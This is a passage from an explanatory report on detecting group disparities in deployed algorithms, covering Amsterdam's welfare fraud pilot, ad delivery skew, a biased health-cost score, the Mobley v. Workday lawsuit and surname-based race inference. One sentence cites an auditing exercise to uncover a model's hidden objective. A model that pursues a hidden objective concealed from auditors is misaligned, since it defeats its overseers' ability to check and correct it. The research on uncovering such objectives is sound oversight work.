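The difference reaches the usual significance threshold of 1.96 only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of men. The first version of the model wrongly flagged 14% of Dutch and 18% of non-Dutch applicants, so the pilot's result is probably near that threshold. Lighthouse Reports thinks the pilot flagged applicants at too low a score, which would have produced more mistaken flags and so a clearer result. But the city supplied figures for eight ways of dividing applicants, such as by sex, age or citizenship. If the eight comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

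The model had earlier favoured women, so the reversal is a larger change than the final gap. But that change is the difference between two uncertain gaps. If the earlier trial was as large as the pilot, and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of the better-treated sex each time, the change would have a z of about 2.1, which is again close to the threshold for significance. The uncertainty is probably greater for nationality, because groups of unequal size give less precise comparisons. If a third of the applicants were non-Dutch, the gap would have to be about four percentage points to be significant.

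The reversals are therefore suggestive but unproven. The official evaluation also called its bias analysis inconclusive. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, which is weaker than saying that it was.

If the reversals were real, their cause is uncertain. Reweighting is consistent with the direction of the nationality gap, because it gave more weight to suspicious cases involving Western nationals. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same reweighted model had treated the groups almost equally on earlier applications, and nobody had reweighted the data by sex. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 and 2022. The staff who decided whether a flag was mistaken may also have applied different standards once their decisions had consequences. The live model's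 mistakes were skewed in the same direction as the caseworkers' mistakes. This could be a coincidence or have a shared cause, such as how investigators judge applications from Dutch people and women.

De Koning's team wanted another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in about 3,800 to 6,400 applications, depending on which dates for the pilot are right. If the true rates were 15% for men and 18.3% for women, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 4,000 applications, so a year would probably have been enough to settle whether the rates differed by sex. It would also have meant wrongly flagging roughly 600 to 1,100 people, though the first employee to check a flag would have cleared some of them.

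### Who sees an advertisement

An earlier case from online advertising gives clearer evidence that live operation can itself produce a disparity. An advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform then decides which members of it see the advertisement. Researchers and journalists had mostly studied the advertisers' choices until *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) examined the platform's decisions.

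In a paired-advertisement experiment, researchers buy two advertisements that differ in one respect, aim them at the same broad audience and compare who sees each. Ali and colleagues found that Facebook showed advertisements to different demographic groups at different rates even when the advertiser had aimed them at everyone. The advertiser's budget and the advertisement's content each contributed significantly to the skew.

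The budget matters because advertisers compete for each person's attention. If other firms pay more to reach young women, an advertisement with a small budget will be outbid for many of them and shown mostly to men. The content matters because the platform tries to predict who will find an advertisement relevant. It may show a vacancy for lorry drivers mainly to men because it predicts that men will click on it. Even if that prediction is accurate on average, a woman who would have wanted the job may never see it.

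A platform could find part of this skew before launch by running its relevance predictions on stored data. The part caused by competition is harder to predict because it depends on what thousands of other advertisers are willing to pay at that moment. An outside tester has to buy the ads and observe the results.

Galdón-Clavell's review of the field cites two studies with similar findings. In a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker, advertisements for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men despite neutral targeting. A 2021 audit by Imana and colleagues showed that a platform's own optimisation can reproduce the gender gaps of different occupations, whatever targeting the advertiser chooses. These experiments are several years old, and Facebook's owner, Meta, has since built a system to reduce such skew in some advertisements, so they are poor evidence of how the platform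 works today.

Researchers needed Facebook's live auctions and real users to find the skew in who saw advertisements, but they did not need anything like Facebook's volume. If men make up 50% of the people who see one advertisement and 40% of those who see another, about 385 viewers of each are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In Amsterdam, a pilot of under 1,600 applications was enough to raise concern, and a few thousand would probably have been enough to confirm or dismiss it. Earlier tests in both cases lacked live conditions, which a system can meet long before it handles millions of cases.

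### Silent trials

Developers can test a system under some live conditions without launching it by running a silent trial, in which the system runs on real cases as they arrive but nobody acts on its output. This captures the current mix of cases at little risk to the people concerned.

Amsterdam's first trial came close to a silent test on current applications, but the applications it used were at least a year old by the time of the pilot. The city could have run the reweighted model on applications from early 2023 without acting on its flags. That might have shown, before any flag led to an investigation, whether the balance between groups still held.

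A silent trial cannot show how applicants respond to a system or how staff use its advice. It also does not, by itself, identify which flags were mistaken. Amsterdam addressed this by having experts reinvestigate the flagged applications, which is expensive. In hiring, the equivalent would be to employ the people the system rejected.

### Pilots and staged release

A pilot puts the system into real use for a limited time or in a limited place. It can reveal how staff and the public react, but it exposes real people to the system's mistakes. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advised Amsterdam, objected in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also wrote that the algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

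A pilot is most informative when the old process continues alongside it. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether a gap between groups comes from the model or from a change that would have affected caseworkers too. Accounts of Amsterdam's pilot differ on whether the old process continued. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, leaving the city nothing to compare it with.

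Comparing the disparities in two processes takes many more cases than measuring the disparity in one. If the city had sent half of its 1,600 applications to the model and half to caseworkers, each process would have handled about 400 from each sex. With around 17% of applications wrongly flagged, the gap between the sexes would have had to differ between the model and caseworkers by more than seven percentage points to be statistically significant. The city would have needed four times as many applications to estimate that difference as precisely as it could estimate a single gap from all 1,600. Having the model and a caseworker judge the same applications would reduce the number needed, as pairing does in counterfactual tests.

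Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that removing bias against migrants overall could leave bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. These groups are small, so a pilot of 1,600 applications could have detected only very large disparities affecting them.

In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a small share of users or cases and increases the share if no problem appears. Choosing the early cases at random matters because volunteers and early adopters may differ from everyone else. The method suits large services, since 1% of a popular chatbot's users can be millions of people. It is less suitable for a city. A first stage covering 5% of Amsterdam's pilot would have included 80 applications, enough to detect only a very large gap between groups. An organisation with so few cases may need to use the system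 on all of them for months to gather the evidence a large company could gather in an afternoon.

Neither method captures slow changes. A summer-long pilot ends before the system's decisions can feed back into its next round of training, and it cannot show what will happen when the applicants or the economy change. Because of these limits, passing a pilot is a weak reason to stop measuring a system, even though it is a reason to begin using it.

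Stopping a pilot can also leave unfair decisions in place. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

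## The records that monitoring needs and who holds them

Amsterdam could compare its model with its caseworkers because it could link applications to decisions, to later judgements of whether those decisions were right, and to facts about the applicants. An organisation that buys its AI system from a vendor often holds only some of these records.

To measure a group disparity fully, someone has to join six records for every case: the input, the system's output, the version of the model, what a person then decided, how the case turned out, and the person's group. Each missing record rules out some measurements and leaves others possible:

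| Missing record | What one can still measure | What one cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Selection and error rates by group | Whether the groups sent different kinds of case |
| Output | Disparities in final decisions | Whether the system or the staff produced them |
| Model version | Rates over a whole period | Whether an update or a new setting changed them |
| Human decision | Disparities in the system's recommendations | What then happened to the people |
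| Real outcome | Selection rates and impact ratios | Error rates |
| Person's group | Overall rates, and the effect of swapping names in a test | How the groups compare in real use |

The records also need a shared case number. An employer may have scores in one database and hiring decisions in another, and without a common number nobody can tell which score preceded which decision. The saved input has to be the version the system originally scored, because applicants edit their CVs and rerunning the system on the new version may give a different score.

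Monitoring needs a record of the model version because one vendor may sell several systems under one name. Workday, an American company, offers recruitment software with three AI features that match applicants to jobs. According to the company's account in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), two different companies built the features and trained them on different data, and each employer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. Someone who knows only that an employer uses Workday therefore does not know which feature, if any, scored a particular applicant.

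### Late and one-sided outcomes

The actual outcome is usually the hardest record to get. It may take a year to learn whether a new employee is good at the job, and several years to learn whether a borrower repays. If a vendor updates its model every three months, the model used for a decision will be four updates old by the time a one-year outcome is known.

Early outcomes can also mislead. Suppose 10% of borrowers in each of two groups eventually default, but most defaults in group A happen in the first year and most in group B happen in the third. After a year, the lender will see a large difference in default rates that later disappears. Comparing only loans that are at least three years old avoids this mistake, but the lender has to wait three years to make the comparison.

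Some outcomes never arrive. In the earlier example of the driving licences, a clerk could look up rejected applicants in a register, but no register lists how well they would have done the job. In another invented example, an employer hires everyone whom its system passes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hired | 600 | 400 |
| Hired, and did well | 480 | 320 |
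| Rejected | 400 | 600 |
| Rejected, but would have done well | unknown | unknown |

Four out of five hires do well in both groups, but the employer cannot calculate how often the system rejects people who would have done well. If all 600 rejected applicants in group B would have done well, the system has rejected 600 of that group's 920 good applicants, or 65%. If none would have done well, the figure is zero. For group A, the figure is between zero and 45%. These records are compatible with a large disparity in either direction, and collecting ten times as many of the same kind would not narrow the ranges.

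Random review narrows the range. The employer picks some rejected applicants at random and hires them anyway. Say it takes 50 from each group, and 10 of those from group A and 20 of those from group B do well. Scaled up, that means about 80 of the 400 rejected applicants in group A would have done well, and 240 of the 600 in group B:

share of good applicants rejected = good applicants rejected ÷ (good applicants rejected + good applicants hired)

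This gives 80 ÷ 560, or 14%, for group A and 240 ÷ 560, or 43%, for group B. With only 50 reviews per group, the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21% for group A and from 33% to 50% for group B. But these ranges do not overlap, so a hundred extra hires would be enough to reveal the disparity.

Few employers will hire a hundred people whom their own system advised against. Lenders who approved loans their system advised against would lose money on some of them, and a city that investigated welfare applicants at random would investigate many who had done nothing wrong. Recruiters could instead reread a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores. That costs far less, but it gives only a second opinion and doesn't show how the applicants would have performed in the job. The recruiters may also share the system's bias.

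Another partial remedy uses only the people already hired. If the system passes everyone above a certain score, the employer can compare the job performance of hires who barely passed. If those from group B do much better than those from group A, the system has probably held group B to a higher standard. There may be few such hires, though, and their performance is weak evidence about applicants who scored far below the cutoff. The comparison also relies on managers to rate both groups fairly.

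### A health-care score that predicted cost

Hospitals are often better placed than employers to monitor for disparities, because they can learn how ill patients are whether or not an algorithm selected them for help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) used such records to expose one of the best-known disparities in medical AI. They examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites industry estimates that health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

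The researchers used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

The cause was the algorithm's target, the cost of a patient's care, which its developers used as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. Two patients might have the same five chronic illnesses, but care for one costs $8,000 a year, while care for the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, costs $5,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly would still rank the first patient ahead of the second.

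The disparity appeared when the researchers compared the scores with patients' illness, which was already in the hospital's records. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed it because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, such models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that, among patients receiving extra help, removing the disparity would raise the share who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They studied one algorithm at one medical centre and said that the findings might not apply elsewhere, a caveat that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats. People who seldom see a doctor also collect fewer diagnoses, so medical records can understate how ill they are. If that was true of the Black patients in this study,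 the real gap was wider than the measured one.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later examined how much data the discovery needed by testing a detection method called AEquity on a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. The sample was enough to identify which of three targets (total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions) produced the least bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which risk factors a model should use in the same case. Its general argument is that when the target is a poor stand-in for the intended outcome, extra information can make the selection of patients worse, because the model gets better at predicting the wrong thing.

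This disparity was therefore not rare, and live use did not cause it. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the developer could have found it before launch by linking insurance claims to clinical data and checking what the cost target meant for each group. That seems right. The paper also argues that no check before launch can determine who will enrol in the extra care, because enrolment depends on whether staff can reach patients, earn their trust and speak their language.

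Even complete records are useless if nobody analyses them. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a later check on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The review explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a population. These figures concern overall accuracy, but a doctor who cannot tell that a model misses most cases is even less likely to notice that it misses more in one group.

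### Records divided between vendor and deployer

Obermeyer and colleagues had risk scores and medical records for the same patients. In many other settings, the records are split between the vendor and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. The vendor knows how its model calculates a score and when the model changed, while the deployer knows what its staff decided and perhaps how each case turned out.

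*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report mentioned earlier, describes the difficulties this causes. The three workshops were held in April and May 2025, with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from universities and industry. The literature review covered 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' remarks by theme.

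One gap they describe is that developers of general-purpose models do not know how people use the models unless a business customer monitors that use and reports back. Deployers also have trouble finding out what providers do. One participant complained of not knowing what outside application providers would do with the organisation's data. Some employees also use AI services through their personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record of that use.

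Vendors and deployers also cannot always pool their records. Activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent, and a vendor may have promised its business customers to keep their logs private. The report also cites an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A deployer investigating a vendor's model usually lacks that access too.

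Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published arguments but did not count how often each obstacle occurs. They focused on generative AI, such as chatbots, and none of their six categories of monitoring is specifically about group disparities. Their report is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are in hiring or welfare.

The division matters more because the employer may be liable even if it lacks the vendor's records. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, as saying that legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor", though Bana adds that it probably depends on the vendor. *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, advises employers to negotiate access to their applicant data, scores and any bias test results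 before they sign a contract.

Records that monitoring needs are sometimes deleted too early or never made. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days cannot match them to outcomes that become known only after a year. In Barcelona, nobody recorded the analysts' search filters. CDF Labor Law notes that American employers must already preserve application records, and warns that saving only the application forms is not enough. If an employer has kept no data on adverse impact, a regulator or an opponent in court may be able to treat the missing data as a sign of adverse impact.

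### How outsiders get access

Journalists, researchers and applicants usually start with none of the six records. Researchers can get the fullest data by agreement with the vendor, as they did when pymetrics shared four million applications. But vendors can refuse, and those that agree may be the ones that expect to look good. Researchers can instead get data from a deployer, such as the hospital's patient records, but these data usually cover only one organisation's use of the system.

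Freedom-of-information laws give journalists a right to request records from public bodies, though seldom from private companies, and generally protect personal files from release. To work within these limits, journalists can specify an analysis for the public body to run, and the body can release only the totals, as Amsterdam did. But the journalists then have to trust the figures they receive, and request another analysis each time something looks odd.

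Testers can open test accounts, buy advertisements or send made-up applications and record the results without cooperation from whoever holds the data. But they see only what an ordinary user would, so they cannot tell from a rejection email whether a model or a recruiter made the decision. A company's terms of use may also forbid such tests.

A court can order a company to hand over records it would rather withhold. In AI hiring, the main test of how much access such orders provide is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court for Northern California.

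### What *Mobley v. Workday* has opened

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants. The court has accepted that Workday can count as an "agent" of those employers because they plausibly delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

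In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue an age claim together, and more than 15,000 have since joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. There are plenty of applications to analyse, but the data has been hard to get. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's software in 2024 alone.

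Even getting the employers' names took time. HR Dive reported that Workday objected that showing applicants its full customer list would harm its business, and in August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed it to give the list of customers that had enabled its AI features to an outside administrator. The plaintiffs' lawyers also caused some of the delay. They received a customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any employers by mid-January 2026, as Lin complained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

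The most important ruling on data came on 29 May 2026, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Under the federal rules, a party has to produce only what it possesses or controls. Workday's contract makes each customer the owner of its data, and the judge found that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs had by then subpoenaed outside organisations, some of which said the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday, and the judge encouraged everyone to work out a solution.

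Beeler also refused to release the results of Workday's own bias tests. She accepted that they were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to advise the company. Favro adds in *AI Governance* that Workday had restricted the data, code and results to people who needed them to give legal advice.

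This gives companies a reason to keep bias test results from the engineers and managers who can change the system, though they need the results most. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run the tests under lawyers' direction, and Favro suggests limiting access to lawyers and the technical experts who work under them. The judge protected Workday's tests partly because the company said they were not for business use. Without such protection, however, companies might test less for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Both effects are plausible, and it is hard to say which is larger.

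The plaintiffs did win access to some of the records Workday keeps as an employer, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring. These include its EEO-1 reports, a type of report that large American employers use to count their staff by race, sex and type of job. The reports cover employees but not applicants, so they aren't enough on their own to calculate a selection rate.

Workday has voluntarily published one analysis. Its *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises a study by an outside firm, Secretariat, which found no evidence of disparate impact in the grades that one of the three features gave Workday's own applicants. The study covers six months of applications for the five most applied-for job profiles in the New York City area, and excludes anyone who did not state their race or gender. Workday cautions that results may differ in other settings,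 and a study this narrow is weak evidence about results at the more than 11,500 organisations that use its software.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to reject the larger classes and break up the age group, and Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that an AI feature ever scored them. Workday also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

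That second argument is weaker than it sounds. Employers made about 27 million offers on the 356 million applications of 2024, or fewer than eight per hundred, so most applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI. A useful analysis would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants, both at employers with the features and at employers without them. The plaintiffs' expert has not compared applicants by age because, according to Workday, the data obtained in discovery do not include their ages.

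## Measuring by group when group membership is not recorded

Without the applicants' ages, nobody can tell whether the tools in *Mobley v. Workday* reject older people more often, no matter how many applications are available. An organisation that does not know people's groups can ask them, link its records to another dataset that includes this information, or infer it from names, addresses or photographs. Each method misses different people, and the resulting errors can hide or exaggerate a disparity.

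### Asking, linking and inferring

Researchers generally treat a person's own answer as the best measure of race or ethnicity, but many people never give one. *Heuristic Algorithms for Assigning Hispanic Ethnicity* cites a large American health insurer that tried for four years to collect this information and got it for only a third of its members. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, attribute such gaps to the cost of collecting the information and people's fear of discrimination. Job applicants may also hide their sex when the other sex dominates the occupation, according to a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. The people with most reason to fear discrimination may therefore be the hardest to identify in data meant to detect it. People who do answer also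 risk discrimination if the decision-maker sees their answer.

Some organisations are not allowed to ask people about group membership. American lenders must record applicants' race for mortgages but generally cannot collect it for car loans or credit cards.

A researcher might avoid a new questionnaire by linking existing records, for example by matching a company's customers to a state's voter register. But *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) notes that the vast majority of American states do not collect race when people register to vote. In the states that do, linking still leaves out non-citizens, people who never registered, and people who have changed their name or address since registering. It also uses people's information for a purpose other than the one they gave it for. The linked dataset may also be wrong. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories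 in biomedical research* cites a study in which existing datasets misclassified over 80% of the people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

Inference produces a proxy label, a guess at a person's group from other data. The simplest method checks surnames against a list. *Surname lists to identify South Asian and Chinese ethnicity from secondary data* tested this in Ontario, where the list identified only 654 of 1,400 people who identified as South Asian. The list excluded surnames that other groups share, so about 90% of the people it labeled were South Asian, but it missed everyone with a shared name.

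An auditor could infer people's sex from photographs, but the face analysis products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to a third of the time. An auditor who used such a product would make the most mistakes about these women, whose treatment most needed checking.

### What non-response does

Missing answers do not always bias a result. Suppose a system selects 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 of 1,000 from group B, and half of each group say which group they belong to. If answering has nothing to do with being selected, the people who answer will include about 300 selected applicants from A and 250 from B. Their selection rates are still about 60% and 50%, and the only drawback is a smaller sample.

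Now suppose the employer sends out the form after announcing its decisions, and in group B 60% of selected applicants reply but only 40% of rejected applicants do. The employer hears from 300 selected and 200 rejected applicants, so group B's selection rate appears to be 60% and the ten-point gap disappears. Collecting data from more applicants would not correct this error if the response rates stayed the same.

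Leaving out non-responders biases a comparison of selection rates when selected and rejected people in the same group answer at different rates. Different response rates between groups do not cause bias on their own. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B answer, both estimated selection rates are still right on average, although B's will be less precise.

Asking people for their group before the decision helps, because the result then cannot influence their answer. It does not remove the problem entirely, because people who expect unfair treatment may both withhold their group and apply for different jobs.

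An employer can also compare the overall selection rates of people who answered and people who didn't, which requires no group labels. In the example these rates are 60% and 50%, which suggests that the two kinds of applicant differ. The check is rough because the rates could differ harmlessly if one group answers more often, or match if two biases cancel out. At pymetrics, about 60% of applicants had no race on record, so even a modest difference between those who answered and those who didn't could matter.

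### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The standard American method for filling such gaps is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it, and financial regulators later adopted it. It combines what a surname suggests about a person's race with what their address suggests:

P(race given surname and area) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(area given race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". One multiplies the two numbers for each race, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add to 100%.

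Take an invented woman called Ellis. The census shows the racial mix of everyone with her surname, and the share of each racial group in the whole country that lives in her area:

| | People named Ellis | Share of the national group living in her area | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.60 | 21% |
| Black | 35% | 6 in 100,000 | 2.10 | 75% |
| All others | 5% | 2 in 100,000 | 0.10 | 4% |

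(The products leave out the common factor of 1 in 100,000.) Going by her surname alone, Ellis is probably White. Adding her address makes it more likely that she is Black, because a Black American is six times as likely as a White American to live in that area.

In the third column, the formula needs the share of all Black Americans who live in the area, which is easy to confuse with the share of the area's residents who are Black. The surname figures already reflect how large each group is nationally, so using the area's racial mix would count that size twice.

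The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a racial group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that this assumption often fails, for instance because relatives who share a surname live near one another. The census list also covers only surnames shared by at least 100 people (*Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*), so for anyone with a rarer name the method relies almost entirely on the address. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) adds that the list omits many minority surnames and that the census often undercounts minority groups.

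### How often the labels are right

Many users turn the probabilities into a single label by choosing the likeliest race, which would make Ellis Black. Xin and colleagues compared such labels with the race that 1.85 million voters in North Carolina had reported when they registered. They used a version of the method that also takes account of first names. Their counts give two measures of accuracy:

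| Group | Share of the labels that are correct | Share of the group's members who get the right label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 79% |
| Black | 74% | 65% |
| Asian | 67% | 57% |
| Others | 20% | 13% |

Overall, 81% of the labels are correct, but that figure depends heavily on the White majority. About a third of Black voters were labeled White. The last row includes everyone outside the four named groups, and for them the labels are almost useless.

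Published accuracy figures often sound better than this. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* reports "concordance statistics" of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four main groups. A concordance of 0.93 for Black borrowers means that if one picks a Black borrower and a non-Black borrower at random, the method gives the Black borrower the higher probability of being Black 93% of the time, not that 93% of the labels are correct.

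Labels also distort the size of each group. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) labelled Florida's voters, and the labels overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. These errors fell to 1.4 and 0.8 points when they added up the probabilities instead, which would count Ellis as three quarters of a Black voter and about a fifth of a White one.

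### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a system selects 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and an auditor has only proxy labels. Of the people labelled A, 95% really belong to A. Of those labelled B, only 80% belong to B. If the mislabelled people fare like the rest of their true group, the auditor will measure these selection rates:

labelled A: 95% × 60% + 5% × 50% = 59.5%

labelled B: 80% × 50% + 20% × 60% = 52%

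The measured gap is 7.5 points instead of 10. In general, random mislabelling shrinks a gap by the sum of the two error rates:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of A labels that are wrong − share of B labels that are wrong)

Here that is 10 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.20). Chasalow and colleagues derive the same rule for people living in one area.

Detecting the smaller gap takes about 1.8 times as many cases, or 685 per group instead of 385. The extra cases make up for the lost statistical power but do not correct the bias in the estimate. Even with unlimited data, the auditor would still arrive at the incorrect figure of 7.5 points.

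A shrunken gap can also make a system appear to meet a legal threshold that it fails. If the true selection rates were 60% and 45%, the impact ratio would be 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. With the same labelling errors, the auditor would measure 59.25% and 48%, a ratio of 0.81.

An auditor who knew the error rates, perhaps from a sample of people who had stated their group, could recover the true gap by dividing 7.5 by 0.75, but only if the errors are unrelated to the decisions.

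### When proxies exaggerate a gap

In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loan pricing. The case ended in a $98 million settlement, and critics objected that the method overstated racial disparities. Their objection seems to contradict the arithmetic above. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), Chen, Kallus and colleagues set out to explain the discrepancy.

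A hypothetical town has a rich neighbourhood and a poor one. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a lender approves all of them. The poor one has 30 people from A and 70 from B, and the lender approves none of them. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone by the majority group of their neighbourhood will measure rates of 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points.

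The labels exaggerate the gap because the labelling errors depend on wealth. The members of B whom the auditor mislabels as A live in the rich neighbourhood and got their loans. Counting them as A removes approvals from B, and counting the poor members of A as B adds rejections to B.

In a second town, the lender slightly favours group B among neighbours:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
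|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 49 of 70 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Poor neighbourhood | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
| Both | 55% | 45% |

The true gap is 10 points in favour of A, but the neighbourhood labels give 73% and 27%, a gap of 46.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group instead of labelling them. Each resident of the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. In the first town this gives the correct gap of 40 points, because the lender treats neighbours from the two groups alike. In the second it gives about 18 points, which is too high but much closer than 46. If the lender had favoured members of A over their neighbours in B, the weighted gap would have been too small.

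The researchers then tried both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which the applicants' own answers were available. Labels overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weights understated them. A stricter standard for assigning a label made matters worse. When the researchers labelled only people whose probability for some race exceeded 90%, they had to leave out 63% of applicants, and the overstatement grew. The Black applicants who remained lived in overwhelmingly Black areas, where approval rates were lower. (The public records contain no surnames, so the researchers guessed race from location alone, which ties the mistakes more closely to neighbourhood than BISG would.)

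Proxy labels for race can exaggerate some gaps and shrink others in the same data. Xin and colleagues assigned each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of their age and sex in their postcode. Using self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Random labelling errors would have shrunk this gap to $1.71. With the actual proxy labels it was $3.42, because the errors were related to where people lived and so to their assigned premiums. The gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were slightly too small under the proxy labels. This dataset was especially prone to errors tied to place, since premiums varied only by postcode, age and sex. Prices that a lender sets for each individual might show less exaggeration.

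Newer methods are meant to correct the bias. Chasalow and colleagues combine one of these, BIRDiE, with their own method. BIRDiE assumes that a person's name has no effect on the outcome once race and area are taken into account. That is reasonable for many medical outcomes but not for a system that reads CVs, where the auditor may be trying to find out whether the name itself changes the score.

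### Reporting a range

The direction of the error depends on facts the auditor usually doesn't know, such as how a lender treats neighbours of different races. Kallus and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every gap consistent with the data instead of a single estimate.

Sometimes outcomes and group membership are in two datasets that nobody can link person by person. A lender's records might show where applicants live and whether they got a loan, while the census shows the racial mix of each area. Suppose two areas have 100 applicants each, half from group A and half from group B, and the lender approves 60 in each area. It may have approved all 50 members of A and only 10 members of B in each area, or the reverse. The gap in approval rates could therefore be anywhere from 80 percentage points in favour of A to 80 in favour of B.

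The limits come from simple counting. In any area, the number of approved people from A must lie between these two values:

lowest = approved + members of A − all applicants (or zero, if that is negative)

highest = the smaller of approved and members of A

Now suppose that the first area has 95 applicants from A and 5 from B, and the second has the reverse. With 60 approvals in each area, between 55 and 65 of the 100 members of A got loans, and the rest of the 120 approvals went to B. The gap in approval rates is therefore at most 10 percentage points in either direction. Good proxies narrow this range, but more data of the same kind does not, because the range remains even when every count is exact.

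In the researchers' tests, the ranges were often too wide to support a conclusion. They hid the applicants' race in 14,903 mortgage applications and tried to estimate the gaps in approval from county and income. Every range contained both the true gap and zero, so the data could not show which group did better.

A study of doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, produced a clearer result. The researchers used data on 4,891 people to test an algorithm that recommends a high or a low dose for each patient. Certain genetic variants are unusually good proxies because they are closely related both to race and to the right dose. With these proxies, the whole range of possible differences between Asian patients and others lay on one side of zero. Among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend it to Asian patients. The difference between White and Black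 patients remained unclear.

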